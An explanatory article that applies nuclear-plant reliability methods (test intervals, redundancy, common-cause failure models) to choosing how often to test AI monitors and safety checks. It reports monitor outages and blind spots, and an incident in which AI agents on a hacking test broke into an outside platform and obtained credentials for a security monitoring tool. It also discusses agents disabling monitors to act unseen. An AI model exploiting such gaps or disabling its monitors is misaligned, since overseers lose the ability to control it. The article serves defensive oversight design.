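# How often to test AI monitors and safety checks when their failures are correlated

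## What AI monitors are and how they fail unnoticed

An AI monitor watches the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and can flag or stop them. It may be a list of rules, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Monitors are one kind of safety check, which is any safeguard that people expect to act when needed. Other kinds include filters, isolation from outside systems and shutdown controls. Checks matter most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. A single command can delete a company's database or publish a password, so developers often add checks that act before an agent's proposed command runs.

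A check can stop working without anyone noticing, because most of what an agent does is harmless, and on harmless work a broken monitor looks much like a working one. The difference shows when the agent attempts something harmful or someone tests the monitor. Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants have long had to decide how often to run such tests, and the answer depends heavily on whether the backup checks are likely to fail at the same time.

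### A typical set of checks around an agent

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement of a rule layer, one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer. The rule layer in Yang's experiments uses no AI model. Software compares the text of the proposed action with 174 text patterns and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block, or review, which means "ask a human".

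A language-model judge receives the same action's type, tool, content and parameters. It is prompted to rate the action on five kinds of risk and then give one of the same four verdicts. Because the judge works from a command's meaning, it can catch a harmful command whose wording matches no pattern.

The human reviewer receives whatever the other layers escalate, and the value of an escalation depends entirely on what that person does with it. One judge in Yang's experiments answered "review" on 47 of 560 harmful actions. If a human catches all 47, 1.4% of the harmful actions get through, compared with 9.8% if nobody reads the queue and the escalated actions go ahead.

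Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses checks like these in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules that deny a command or require asking the user take effect before any model is involved. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, while most riskier commands go to a classifier built on a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The developers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a command, and they remove the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might have planted instructions there. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if no user is present.

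Other monitors work offline, on records of what an agent has already done. They cannot prevent the first harmful action, but they can alert people who may prevent the next. There are more steps between detection and response, and several of them can fail. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters can discard flagged records, so a high flagging rate does not show that people see the flagged cases.

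An alert can also reach a person without stopping the activity it flags. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI alerted staff to agents scanning the company's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scanning to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The detector had worked in June, but the check also depended on people deciding what to do, and as a whole it had not stopped the agents. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

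### Monitoring the AI and testing the monitor

Most writing about "AI monitoring" concerns the AI system itself. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in use. Its purposes include checking whether the system still works as intended, whether it is open to attack, and whether it complies with the law. Experts at the institute's workshops asked how often to take such measurements, which the paper lists as an open question.

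Testing a monitor means giving it a case, usually a harmful one, whose right answer the tester already knows, and seeing whether the monitor catches it. Ordinary monitoring cannot replace this, because a week without alerts could mean either that the agents did nothing wrong or that the monitor was not working.

Anthropic tested human reviewers this way in the study behind *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which an agent needed their approval to run commands. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Without these planted commands, the approval records would have shown a human check on every command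 but not how rarely the reviewers stopped a dangerous one.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) gives an older example from a Renault car factory, where an image model inspects welds and a monitor raises an alarm when a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to be reliable. An independent French testing laboratory ran the monitor on 11,000 images and found that it caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously flawed ones, depending on the flaw. The test did not measure how accurately the image model judged the welds. The paper's design also includes a slower, offline function that can supervise the monitor while it is in service.

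### Where the reasoning comes from

Engineers developed the method for choosing a test interval, the time between two tests of the same check, for standby safety equipment. An emergency generator at a nuclear plant can stand idle for months. If its fuel line clogs, nobody will notice until the plant loses outside power or an engineer tests the generator. A failure that shows only when the equipment is needed or tested is a *hidden failure*. A *demand* is an occasion when the equipment has to work, such as a power cut. *Unavailability* is the fraction of time the equipment spends in a failed state. A generator that is broken, on average, one day in a hundred has an unavailability of 1%, and if power cuts come at random, it will be broken for about one in a hundred of them.

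Chemical and other process plants apply the same thinking to relief valves and automatic shutdown systems. The industrial standard IEC 61508 grades rarely needed safety functions by how often they fail on demand. Functions in the lowest grade fail dangerously on between one in ten and one in 100 demands, and those in the highest grade fail dangerously on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

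For an AI monitor, a demand is a harmful action that it should stop. The comparison with a generator is useful but inexact, for two reasons. First, a generator is usually idle, while a monitor processes commands all day and blocks some of them. At the software company Gusto, by Anthropic's account, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a block, so anyone counting blocks could treat a sudden fall to zero as a clue that something had broken. Second, a generator either starts or does not, but a working monitor still lets some harm through. The share of harmful cases that it lets through is its *miss rate*. When Anthropic's classifier was fully switched on and given the same dangerous commands as the human testers, it let 11% of them pass. Unavailability and miss rate need separate measurements because a monitor can have a low miss rate whenever it runs and still be off for half the year.

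### Outages

An outage is a complete loss of function. Either the monitor is not running on the traffic it should cover, or its alerts reach nobody.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's own risk report, says the failure involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record for a reviewer to find.

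After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a model to search every message people had sent in the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The missing check seems to have been rarely, if ever, needed, so no harm drew attention to the outage, which helps explain why it lasted so long. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building against a related cause of outages, in which an employee accidentally starts an agent with weaker safeguards.

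### Degradations

A degraded monitor still runs but catches less than it used to, because someone has changed its underlying model, its instructions or its alarm threshold.

Yang found such a change by accident. One of the judges was supposed to run on Claude Opus 5, but on 50 of 112 batches of cases the provider answered with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in the response naming the model used. Yang was recording that field for every call as part of an experiment, but a company that did not record it would have had little chance of noticing the change.

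In another of Yang's judges, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, raised the number of harmful actions let through from 21 to 95 out of 560. False alarms fell from 76 to 4 out of 379 harmless actions. Users notice false alarms at once and complain about them, but they don't notice misses, so a team that judged the change by complaints would have seen it as an improvement, even though the miss rate had risen more than fourfold.

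People also get worse as they review more requests, and faster than AI monitors do. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor can also work exactly as its builders intended and still miss a whole kind of case. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections of test cases. In a third, which covered cloud accounts, software supply chains and similar matters, it missed 46 of 87 (53%) because its rules did not cover those areas.

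In that instance the judges made up for most of the gap. No judge missed more than three of the 46, counting escalations as catches. The more serious problem is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of case that several working monitors have all missed since they went into service. Three of Yang's judges, built on different models from one vendor, all let through the same 26 of the 560 harmful actions. Some of those actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang's data cannot show how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Either way, an operator who runs all three judges still misses those 26 actions.

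Developers can find a monitor's blind spot and still be unable to fix it. When Anthropic tried its classifier on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous step, such as overwriting a shared code history, but accepted a vague request like "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for it. The developers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version they tried outweighed its benefits.

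### What periodic testing can shorten

Regular testing limits how long an outage lasts. If Anthropic had sent one known harmful request through the contractor platforms every month, the gap would probably have lasted about a month, plus the time to fix it. The same test on ordinary customer traffic would not have exposed the problem. Regular testing also shortens degradations, but finding them takes more test cases, because a monitor that has gone from missing 4% of harmful actions to missing 17% will still pass most single trials.

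Testing monitors more often will not reveal a blind spot they share if the tests leave out the kind of case they miss. The blind spot lasts until someone thinks of that kind of case, or is harmed by one, and then repairs the monitors. IEC 61508, a safety standard used by plant engineers, likewise sets separate requirements for random hardware failures, where probabilities and test intervals apply, and for systematic faults, such as design mistakes.

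### Why a second check may not help

The usual protection against a hidden failure is *redundancy*, which means having more than one check, any one of which is enough to stop the harm. Adding a layer does not always add redundancy. The Claude Code classifier, for example, has two stages and blocks a command only if both flag it. The second stage cuts false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also clears some commands that the first stage correctly flagged, which raises the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

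When either of two checks can stop an action, the benefit of having both depends on their *independence*, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. If each check misses one harmful action in ten, about one in a hundred gets past both when they are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same cases. Measured pairs of language-model judges fall somewhere in between. Similarly, two monitors that break down at unrelated times will seldom be down together, so a fairly long test interval may be tolerable.

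A *common cause* is a single event that disables several checks at once. The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a common cause because it removed both the blocking and the logs that could have revealed that the blocking was gone. When a provider replaces a model, every judge built on it can change on the same day. An intruder can also be a common cause. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Afterwards OpenAI called for several overlapping, independent controls and announced automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. Kaakai and Raffi also ask for the monitor to be independent of the AI it watches, which is hard to achieve when both are language models,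 and harder when both come from the same developer.

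## How test intervals limit risk when failures are independent

When two checks fail for unrelated reasons, they are rarely down at the same time, even if weeks pass between tests. Reliability engineers have used this fact to make a good case for infrequent testing.

### One check

Suppose an operator tests a monitor at a regular interval, T, and immediately repairs any failure the test finds. The monitor's *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of new hidden failures per unit of time. This example assumes λ = 0.5 a year, or one hidden failure every two years on average. The value was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and doesn't come from measuring a real monitor.

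Just after a test, the operator knows that the monitor works. From then on, the chance that it has failed grows steadily, and after a time t it is about λt. With monthly tests it reaches 4.2% just before the next test, then drops back to zero. A graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of each tooth is half its peak, so the average unavailability is

λT/2.

For monthly tests this comes to 2.1%, or nearly eight days a year.

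Counting failures gives the same answer. If a failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, it begins on average halfway through the interval and lasts T/2, until the next test. With λ failures a year, the monitor is down for a fraction λT/2 of the time. In *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mankamo (1993) uses this reasoning to explain the benefit of testing.

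Zio (2024), in *Availability*, warns that the 2.1% is an average over many months, not the probability that the monitor is down on a particular day. In the example, the monitor works for about two years, then fails and stays down for about two weeks. An intruder who knew the test schedule and attacked on the last day before a test would be twice as likely to find the monitor down as the average implies.

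### What the formula assumes

The straight line λt approximates the exact chance of failure by time t, 1 − e^(−λt), which grows slightly more slowly. Argonne National Laboratory's *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979) derives the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/λT. This gives 2.05% with monthly tests and 21% with yearly tests, compared with 2.08% and 25% from the simple formula. The simple formula overestimates the average but is accurate as long as λT is small.

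Another assumption is that the failure rate is constant, so a failure is as likely in the first week after a test as in the last week before the next one. This is doubtful for software that can break on the day of an update.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Argonne's equations allow for a test that sometimes misses one. If each test has a chance p of missing a failure, some failures last into a second or third interval, and the average rises by a factor of (1 + p)/(1 − p). When p is 0.1, the 2.1% becomes 2.5%. This correction works only if a later test can find a failure that an earlier one missed. Repeating the test doesn't help with a kind of failure it can never detect.

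If the monitor stays down while engineers fix it, the unavailability rises by λ times the repair time. In the example, a two-week repair adds 1.9%, nearly as much as the wait for a monthly test, and even hourly testing would not reduce it. Nuclear regulators limit this exposure by setting a deadline for repairs. *Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1994), a memorandum from the research office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a reactor that may run for three days with one of its standby water lines out of service, after which it must shut down. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to pause it when a repair to its monitor takes too long.

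The assumption about demands, the occasions when the check has to act, is the hardest to transfer to AI. The 2.1% is also the share of harmful actions that occur while the monitor isn't working, provided their timing is unrelated to the monitor's failures. Argonne assumes that real demands are rare compared with tests, and that if equipment fails during a demand, people repair it immediately. A reactor operator will notice a pump that doesn't start in an emergency, but an AI monitor that lets a harmful action through may give no sign of it, so it can go on failing until the next test. If the agent attempts something harmful every day, a two-week failure lets through about fourteen harmful actions in a row.

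Demands can also follow from the failure. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. An agent that switches off a monitor to act unseen causes the failure and the demand together, so λT/2 is not a useful estimate of the risk in that case.

Even when a monitor is running, it misses some dangerous commands. If a classifier with an 11% miss rate, like Anthropic's, were also down 2.1% of the time, 12.9% of dangerous commands would get through. Daily tests would cut this to 11.1%, but no test schedule could bring it below 11% unless the tests led to improvements in the classifier.

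### When testing takes the check offline

Testing can take equipment out of service. An engineer may have to disconnect a pump to test it, and the pump cannot respond to an emergency until someone reconnects it. Argonne finds that the best test interval is zero if this downtime is ignored, and calls the result unrealistic for that reason.

Suppose each test takes the check offline for a time τ. The tests then account for a fraction τ/T of the time, and the total unavailability is

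λT/2 + τ/T.

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where λ/2 = τ/T². Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2τ/λ).

With λ = 0.5 failures a year and tests that take one hour, the best interval is about 8 days. At that interval, hidden failures and tests each account for 0.53% of the time, for a total of 1.1%. The total would be 4.2% with daily tests, nearly all of it from the tests, and 2.2% with monthly tests.

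Total unavailability changes slowly near its minimum, so doubling or halving the best interval raises it by only a quarter. The best interval is also inversely proportional to the square root of λ, so an operator who overestimates λ by a factor of four will test only twice as often as is ideal. A rough estimate of the failure rate is therefore good enough for choosing the interval.

Studies of real equipment also found that results change little near the best test interval. Mankamo describes an analysis of the instruments that measure neutron levels outside a reactor core, which the plant tested every month. The best interval was 90 days, but unavailability varied by only about 10% between intervals of one and four months. Beckjord gives the example of the valves that shut off a reactor's main steam lines. Testing them can disrupt the running plant, and overall risk was lowest at an interval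 of about two months and rose little at slightly longer ones.

### Failures that tests cause

Tests can do harm in ways other than taking equipment offline. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list wear, damage during inspection, incorrect return to service, and removal of the wrong component. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) compares the risk from failures that a test detects with the risk that the test creates. It focuses on equipment wear and on tests that accidentally shut down the reactor, which forces other safety systems to respond.

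Whether a longer interval reduces this harm depends on how soon people notice it. When a test visibly breaks something, the check is out of service only during the repair, so halving the number of tests halves the lost time. In the study of neutron instruments, opening and closing the equipment drawer damaged the cable connectors, which caused almost half of the effective failures. Less frequent testing reduced the damage, and the analysts also suggested ways to avoid the connector problem.

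Testing more or less often does not change how much time a monitor loses to testing errors that nobody notices. Suppose that after one test in 200, the tester forgets to switch the monitor back on. The monitor then stays off until the next test, so on average it is off 0.5% of the time, whether the tests are weekly or yearly. Longer intervals mean fewer such errors, but each one lasts longer. Argonne's equations include a constant term for this kind of error. A brief second test after the monitor returns to service would reduce this downtime more than any change in the interval.

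### Testing an AI monitor while it runs

An operator can often test an AI monitor without taking it offline by sending the test case along the same path as real traffic. The monitor keeps checking other requests during the test, so the downtime per test, τ, is close to zero. The formula then gives a best interval close to zero, so something other than lost protection has to limit how often the operator tests.

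One way to choose the test interval is to minimize total cost. Let c be the cost of a test and h the expected harm, in money, from a year without the monitor. Tests and hidden failures together cost c/T + hλT/2 per year, which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If h is $100,000 and each test takes $50 of an employee's time, the best interval is about 16 days. If an automated test costs ten cents instead, the best interval is about 18 hours. These amounts are invented, but they show why a fully automatic test could reasonably run every day while one that needs a person might run twice a month.

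The demand that tests place on human attention is harder to quantify. Reviewers catch less as they answer more requests, and planted requests add to their workload. Tests can also interrupt real work. For example, an operator who planted commands in a live Claude Code session would need to exclude them from the count of blocks used to decide when to stop the agent. Responders who pause an agent whenever they can't quickly rule out a severe alert would need a fast way to recognise a test.

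Much of the case against frequent testing in nuclear plants is that it wears out engines, valves and connectors. Software does not wear out from use, so that argument does not apply to a classifier.

Automatic self-checks also reduce the need for tests, because λ includes only failures that stay hidden. About two-thirds of the operational failures of the neutron instruments showed up at once in the control room, so the test interval made no difference to them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory took part in research on longer test intervals for digital nuclear equipment that monitors and diagnoses itself. An AI operator could get some of the same benefit from an alarm that sounds when a monitor stops returning verdicts. If the alarm caught two-thirds of the failures in the example, λ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 a year, and tests every three months would keep unavailability as low as monthly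 tests did before. The benefit depends on which failures the alarm can detect, and an alarm for missing verdicts would not detect a monitor that returns "allow" for everything.

### Two checks and three

Now suppose that two checks guard the same agent, and that either can stop a harmful action. They have the same failure rate and fail independently, and the operator tests them on the same day. At a time t after the tests, each has failed with a chance of about λt. The chance that both have failed is (λt)². Averaging this over the interval gives

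(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = λ²T²/3.

For three checks, the average of (λt)³ over the test interval T is λ³T³/4. MathPages' *Average Product of Sawtooth Functions* works through the general pattern. The average probability that all the checks have failed is half its peak for one check, a third for two, a quarter for three, and a fifth for four.

The average chance that both checks are down at once is λ²T²/3. Multiplying their separate averages, λT/2 each, gives λ²T²/4, which is a quarter too low. This is because each check is most likely to be down late in the interval, when the other is too. Splitting the interval in half shows the effect. Each check's average chance of being down is λT/4 in the first half and 3λT/4 in the second. The products are λ²T²/16 and 9λ²T²/16, and their average is 5λ²T²/16, already more than λ²T²/4. Finer divisions bring the result closer to λ²T²/3. With three checks, multiplying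 the averages gives only half of the true figure.

Multiplying the averages is correct when the test dates are unrelated, and Argonne uses it for tests at random times. It is also nearly correct when one check is tested much more often than the other. If an operator tests one check every week and the other every four weeks, MathPages' method gives a true figure only 8% above the product. Spacing the tests of two checks evenly, known as staggered testing, lowers the risk further.

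The same formula follows from counting double failures. The chance that both checks fail within one interval is about (λT)². The later failure comes, on average, two-thirds of the way through the interval, so both checks are down for the remaining T/3. With monthly tests and λ = 0.5 a year, both are down for about ten days roughly once every 48 years. That averages out to 0.06% of the time, or about five hours a year.

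Suppose the operator will accept all the checks being down at once for at most 0.1% of the time. The table gives the fraction of time without any working check at several test intervals.

| Test interval | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.48% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 1 month | 2.1% | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 40 days | 2.7% | 0.10% | 0.004% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 0.52% | 0.05% |
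| 116 days | 7.9% | 0.84% | 0.10% |

A single check would need a test every day and a half to meet the target. Two checks meet it with tests about every 40 days, and three with tests about every 116 days. The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the risk, so the exact curves would allow 41 days for two checks and 124 for three.

Redundancy also makes up for tests that take a check offline. With one-hour tests, a single check is unavailable at least 1.1% of the time, so it cannot meet the target at any interval. Two checks can meet it if the operator tests them one after the other. Switching both off for the same hour every 40 days would leave the agent unguarded for 0.104% of the time, which alone misses the target. When the checks are tested in turn, the agent is unguarded during a test only if the other check has already failed, which adds less than 0.006%. Argonne's "simultaneous"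 tests also take only one component out of service at a time.

The allowed interval is inversely proportional to the failure rate λ. If the true rate is one failure a year instead of one every two years, the 40-day interval for two checks falls to 20 days, and the 116-day interval for three falls to 58. If an operator unaware of the higher rate keeps the longer intervals, the time that two checks are both down rises fourfold, and the time that three are all down rises eightfold. An operator who relies on redundancy to justify long intervals therefore needs a better estimate of λ than one choosing only the cheapest interval for a single check.

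### The case for testing less often

On these assumptions, an operator with two or three independent checks has little reason to test them every week. With weekly tests, two checks already do more than thirty times better than the target. Further tests take staff time, create opportunities for mistakes, and remove very little risk. The operator could instead use that effort to add another check or lower the miss rate of the existing ones.

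Nuclear engineers reached similar conclusions from experience. Kim and colleagues report that people often described the required tests as "too much too often". NEI's *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), guidance from the US nuclear industry's association, lists reasons for changing a test interval, including the cost of the test, wear on equipment, errors the test might cause, and simpler planning of work. It also lists poor performance that calls for more frequent tests.

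Operators of two reactors at the Forsmark plant in Sweden tested each of four emergency diesel generators every week. Three of every four tests only started the generator, and the fourth also ran it under load. The staff thought the start tests were unnecessarily frequent, and analysts who studied the generators' record from 1981 to 1987 agreed. According to Mankamo, the analysts proposed testing each generator every two weeks, with every second test under load. This would halve the number of tests but keep the load test at once every four weeks.

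The South Texas nuclear plant in the United States is the closest example of going from two checks to three. Each of its two reactors had three separate sets of safety equipment, but the plant's test rules resembled those for reactors with two sets. The owner argued that the third set made longer test intervals and repair times acceptable, and calculated how these changes would affect the risk of damage to the reactor core. It withdrew the proposed changes that would have raised that risk by more than 10%. The calculation included common-cause failures, so the case for longer intervals did not depend on treating the three sets as fully independent.

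An operator can even lower risk slightly while testing less often overall, if it chooses carefully which tests to cut back. For Hatch-2, another US reactor, analysts searched by computer through thousands of combinations of 36 rules on test intervals and repair times. The combination they selected shortened three test intervals and relaxed 24 other rules. The calculated frequency of failure for two important cooling functions fell by about 3%, and the plant needed fewer tests overall.

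The weakness of this approach is that an operator can learn little from the absence of double failures. In the monthly example, two independent checks fail together about once in 48 years, and three about once in 1,150 years. The operator should therefore expect to see no double failures in ten years if the checks are independent, but might also see none if the checks shared a cause of failure that strikes once in twenty years. That shared cause would more than double the frequency of double failures, yet most ten-year records would not show it. The case for long intervals is therefore only as strong as the separate evidence that the checks are independent.

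### The same argument for AI systems

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) make an argument with the same structure in *Safety Cases*, an early work on how to show that AI systems are safe. They set out ways for developers to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and one difficulty they consider is rare but disastrous failures. A system handles far more inputs after release than any evaluation can cover, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen in use. They regard showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely as a fundamental problem.

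One proposal for AI safety borrows the use of independent backups from safety engineering, as in car brakes. A brake cable may snap so rarely that it never happens in a test car, but some will snap once many cars are on the road. The manufacturer can fit each wheel with an independent brake, so that the driver can still stop unless all of them fail at once. Similarly, the proposal is to design AI systems so that several models would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe. For example, other models could monitor an agent, so that three different models would have to behave badly for serious harm to result.

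The developer must monitor how often individual models misbehave independently, show that such misbehaviour will not coincide to a dangerous degree, and then deal with causes that could make several models misbehave at once. Independent misbehaviour is tolerable if it is rare enough. Clymer and colleagues suggest widening a system's use in stages, for example by letting it run for longer and longer periods, so that developers can see the rate of misbehaviour rising before coincidences become likely.

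In the mathematics of hidden failures, a failed pump stays failed until someone repairs it. A model can misbehave on one task and behave well on the next, so the test interval doesn't appear in the basic calculation of how often several models misbehave on the same task. If each of three models misbehaves independently on one task in 1,000, all three do so on one task in a billion. At a million tasks a day, that is about once in three years.

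The test interval matters when failure rates change, because it limits how long a rise can go undetected. If each of the three models' failure rates rises tenfold, the joint rate rises a thousandfold, from about one triple failure every thousand days to about one a day. If all three rates climb together between measurements, multiplying their averages underestimates the joint rate, because most of the triple failures happen near the end of the period.

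Clymer and colleagues did not assume that failures would be independent. They warned that correlated misbehaviour could be catastrophic without any earlier warning signs, and they called the arrangement of agent and watchdogs "particularly dubious" because the models share so many inputs. They were more hopeful about ordinary mistakes, arguing that developers could train the watchdogs on different data to make their errors less alike, and could easily check by experiment whether this had worked.

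## How shared causes shorten the safe interval

The 40-day and 116-day intervals for two and three checks hold only if no single event can break all the checks at once. Suppose an operator runs two monitors from different companies, but one settings file controls which traffic reaches each of them. If a mistake in that file switches off both, the agent is unguarded until someone tests one of them, just as it would be with a single monitor.

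### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include such events is the *beta-factor model*, which splits each check's failure rate, λ, into two parts. A fraction β (the *beta factor*) of a check's failures also disable its backups, and the rest affect that check alone. The beta factor is 0 if the checks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

If an operator tests two checks on the same day, at intervals of T, shared failures occur at a rate of βλ. Each one starts, on average, halfway between tests and disables both checks for T/2, so shared failures leave the agent with no working check for a fraction βλT/2 of the time. This is the formula for a single check with the lower failure rate βλ. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, likewise treats the shared cause as one imaginary extra component whose failure brings down the whole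 system.

Each check also fails independently at a rate of (1 − β)λ. As before, the two checks are both down from independent failures for one third of the square of that rate times T. Adding the two parts gives the fraction of time without any working check:

βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3.

As the test interval T gets shorter, the time lost to shared failures falls in proportion to T, while the time lost to independent double failures falls in proportion to T². A shared failure takes only one event, so testing twice as often halves the time until someone finds it but does not make it rarer. An independent double failure takes two events within one interval. Testing twice as often makes it half as frequent and halves how long it lasts, so the time lost falls to a quarter.

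At short intervals, therefore, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. In the running example, with λ = 0.5 failures a year, monthly tests and β = 0.1, shared failures leave the agent unguarded 0.21% of the time and independent failures 0.05%. The two percentages are equal when the interval is about 135 days.

Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with more reliable equipment, a set of three pressure transmitters that each fail about once in 114 years. Two of the three must work. With yearly tests and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute about 87% of the unavailability. For a pair of the same transmitters, where only one must work, the formula above gives a share of 95%. NEI tells nuclear plants that combinations of random failures will typically be negligible once their risk models include common-cause failures.

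### New intervals for the running example

The table shows how often the operator must test to keep the share of time without any working check below 0.1%, the limit used earlier, or below 0.01%. All the checks have λ = 0.5 a year, and the operator tests them on the same day.

| Share of failures that are common (β) | Two checks, 0.1% limit | Three checks, 0.1% limit | Two checks, 0.01% limit | Three checks, 0.01% limit |
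|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 days | 116 days | 12.7 days | 54 days |
| 0.1 | 13.3 days | 14.6 days | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| 0.4 | 3.64 days | 3.65 days | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

With β = 0.1, a shared failure happens about once in 20 years, but allowing for it cuts the safe interval for two checks from 40 days to about 13. With β = 0.4, a shared failure happens about once in five years, and the interval falls below four days. An operator who assumed independence and tested every 40 days would reach 3.5 times the 0.1% limit if β were 0.1, and 11 times the limit if it were 0.4.

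If the same cause can also disable a third check, adding that check lengthens the safe interval by only about 16 minutes at β = 0.4. No number of extra checks can raise the interval above 2U/(βλ), where U is the limit on unguarded time, because at that interval shared failures alone bring unguarded time to the limit. An operator who added a third check and therefore tested only every 116 days would leave the agent unguarded about 3.2% of the time, which is worse than having a single check and testing it every month.

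A third check that shares no causes of failure with the other two is far more useful. If the pair still has β = 0.4 but the third check fails independently, the interval rises from under four days to about two months. For an AI agent, the third monitor might run on separate software, with its own settings and a model from a different provider.

A stricter limit on unguarded time shortens the test interval more when failures share causes. If two checks fail independently, cutting the permitted unguarded time to a tenth divides the interval by √10, or about three. At β = 0.1 the same cut divides the interval by about nine, and at β = 0.4 by about ten. An operator who assumes independent failures and tests three times as often to cut unguarded time to a tenth will cut it only to about a third if shared causes dominate.

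The values 0.1 and 0.4 are illustrative, as is the failure rate. β covers only checks that stop working at the same time. How often two working monitors miss the same harmful action is a separate quantity, which researchers measure with test cases rather than failure records.

### Causes that disable only some of the checks

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every check in the group. This is true by definition for two checks, but for three or more it can exaggerate the danger. The *alpha-factor model* instead sorts failure events by how many checks each one disables. α₁ is the fraction of events that disable exactly one check, α₂ is the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on.

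For two checks, α₂ is the fraction of failure events that disable both, while β is the fraction of each check's failures that it shares with the other. Suppose each check has failed alone nine times and one event has disabled both. There were 19 events, so α₂ is 1/19, or 5.3%. Each check failed ten times, so β is 1/10, or 10%. An operator who confused the two would get the shared-cause part of the risk wrong by a factor of about two.

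For larger groups, the alpha-factor model includes how many components fail together, which β leaves out. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (Picoco and Rychkov, 2024) uses American data for a group of four emergency diesel generators. Of every 1,000 failure events, about 987 disable one generator, seven disable two, between four and five disable three, and one or two disable all four. A beta-factor model fitted to these figures would count every shared failure as a loss of all four generators, overstating how often that happens by a factor of about 5.5. With four AI monitors, the same mistake could lead an operator to test more than five times as often as necessary.

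A *shock model* starts from the events that cause failures. Picoco and Rychkov use one that C. Atwood published in 1986, in which a component can fail on its own or a shock can strike the whole group. A "lethal" shock disables every component. A "non-lethal" shock gives each component the same chance, ρ, of failing, so some may fail while others survive. For the diesel generators, Picoco and Rychkov convert the alpha factors into a ρ of about 0.49, with non-lethal shocks more than 40 times as frequent as lethal ones.

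The distinction affects whether a third monitor is worth adding. Suppose that in the running example β is 0.4 because bad updates occur 0.8 times a year and each has a one-half chance of breaking each monitor. Two monitors still need tests every 3.6 days. A third has an even chance of surviving each update that breaks the other two, so it roughly doubles the interval, to about seven days. If the shared failures all came from lethal shocks, such as a mistake in the common settings file, the third monitor would lengthen the interval by only 16 minutes.

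Failures from a shared cause can also happen one after another. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish shocks that break components simultaneously from stresses, such as heat or vibration, that break them over a period. Picoco and Rychkov built their version of the shock model to reproduce such delays and tested it with ten million simulated 24-hour runs. It is still unclear how to include repairs and whether the delays are realistic over longer periods. When failures are days apart, a test may find the first before the last check fails, so the simple formula may overstate the risk.

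### Staggered testing

The operator can also stagger the tests, which with two checks means testing one halfway between two tests of the other.

For independent failures, staggering helps because the checks are never both at the end of their intervals. Call the checks A and B. During the half-interval after a test of A, if A's last test was a time t ago, B's was t + T/2 ago. The chance that both have failed is about λt × λ(t + T/2). Averaging this from t = 0 to t = T/2 gives

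5λ²T²/24,

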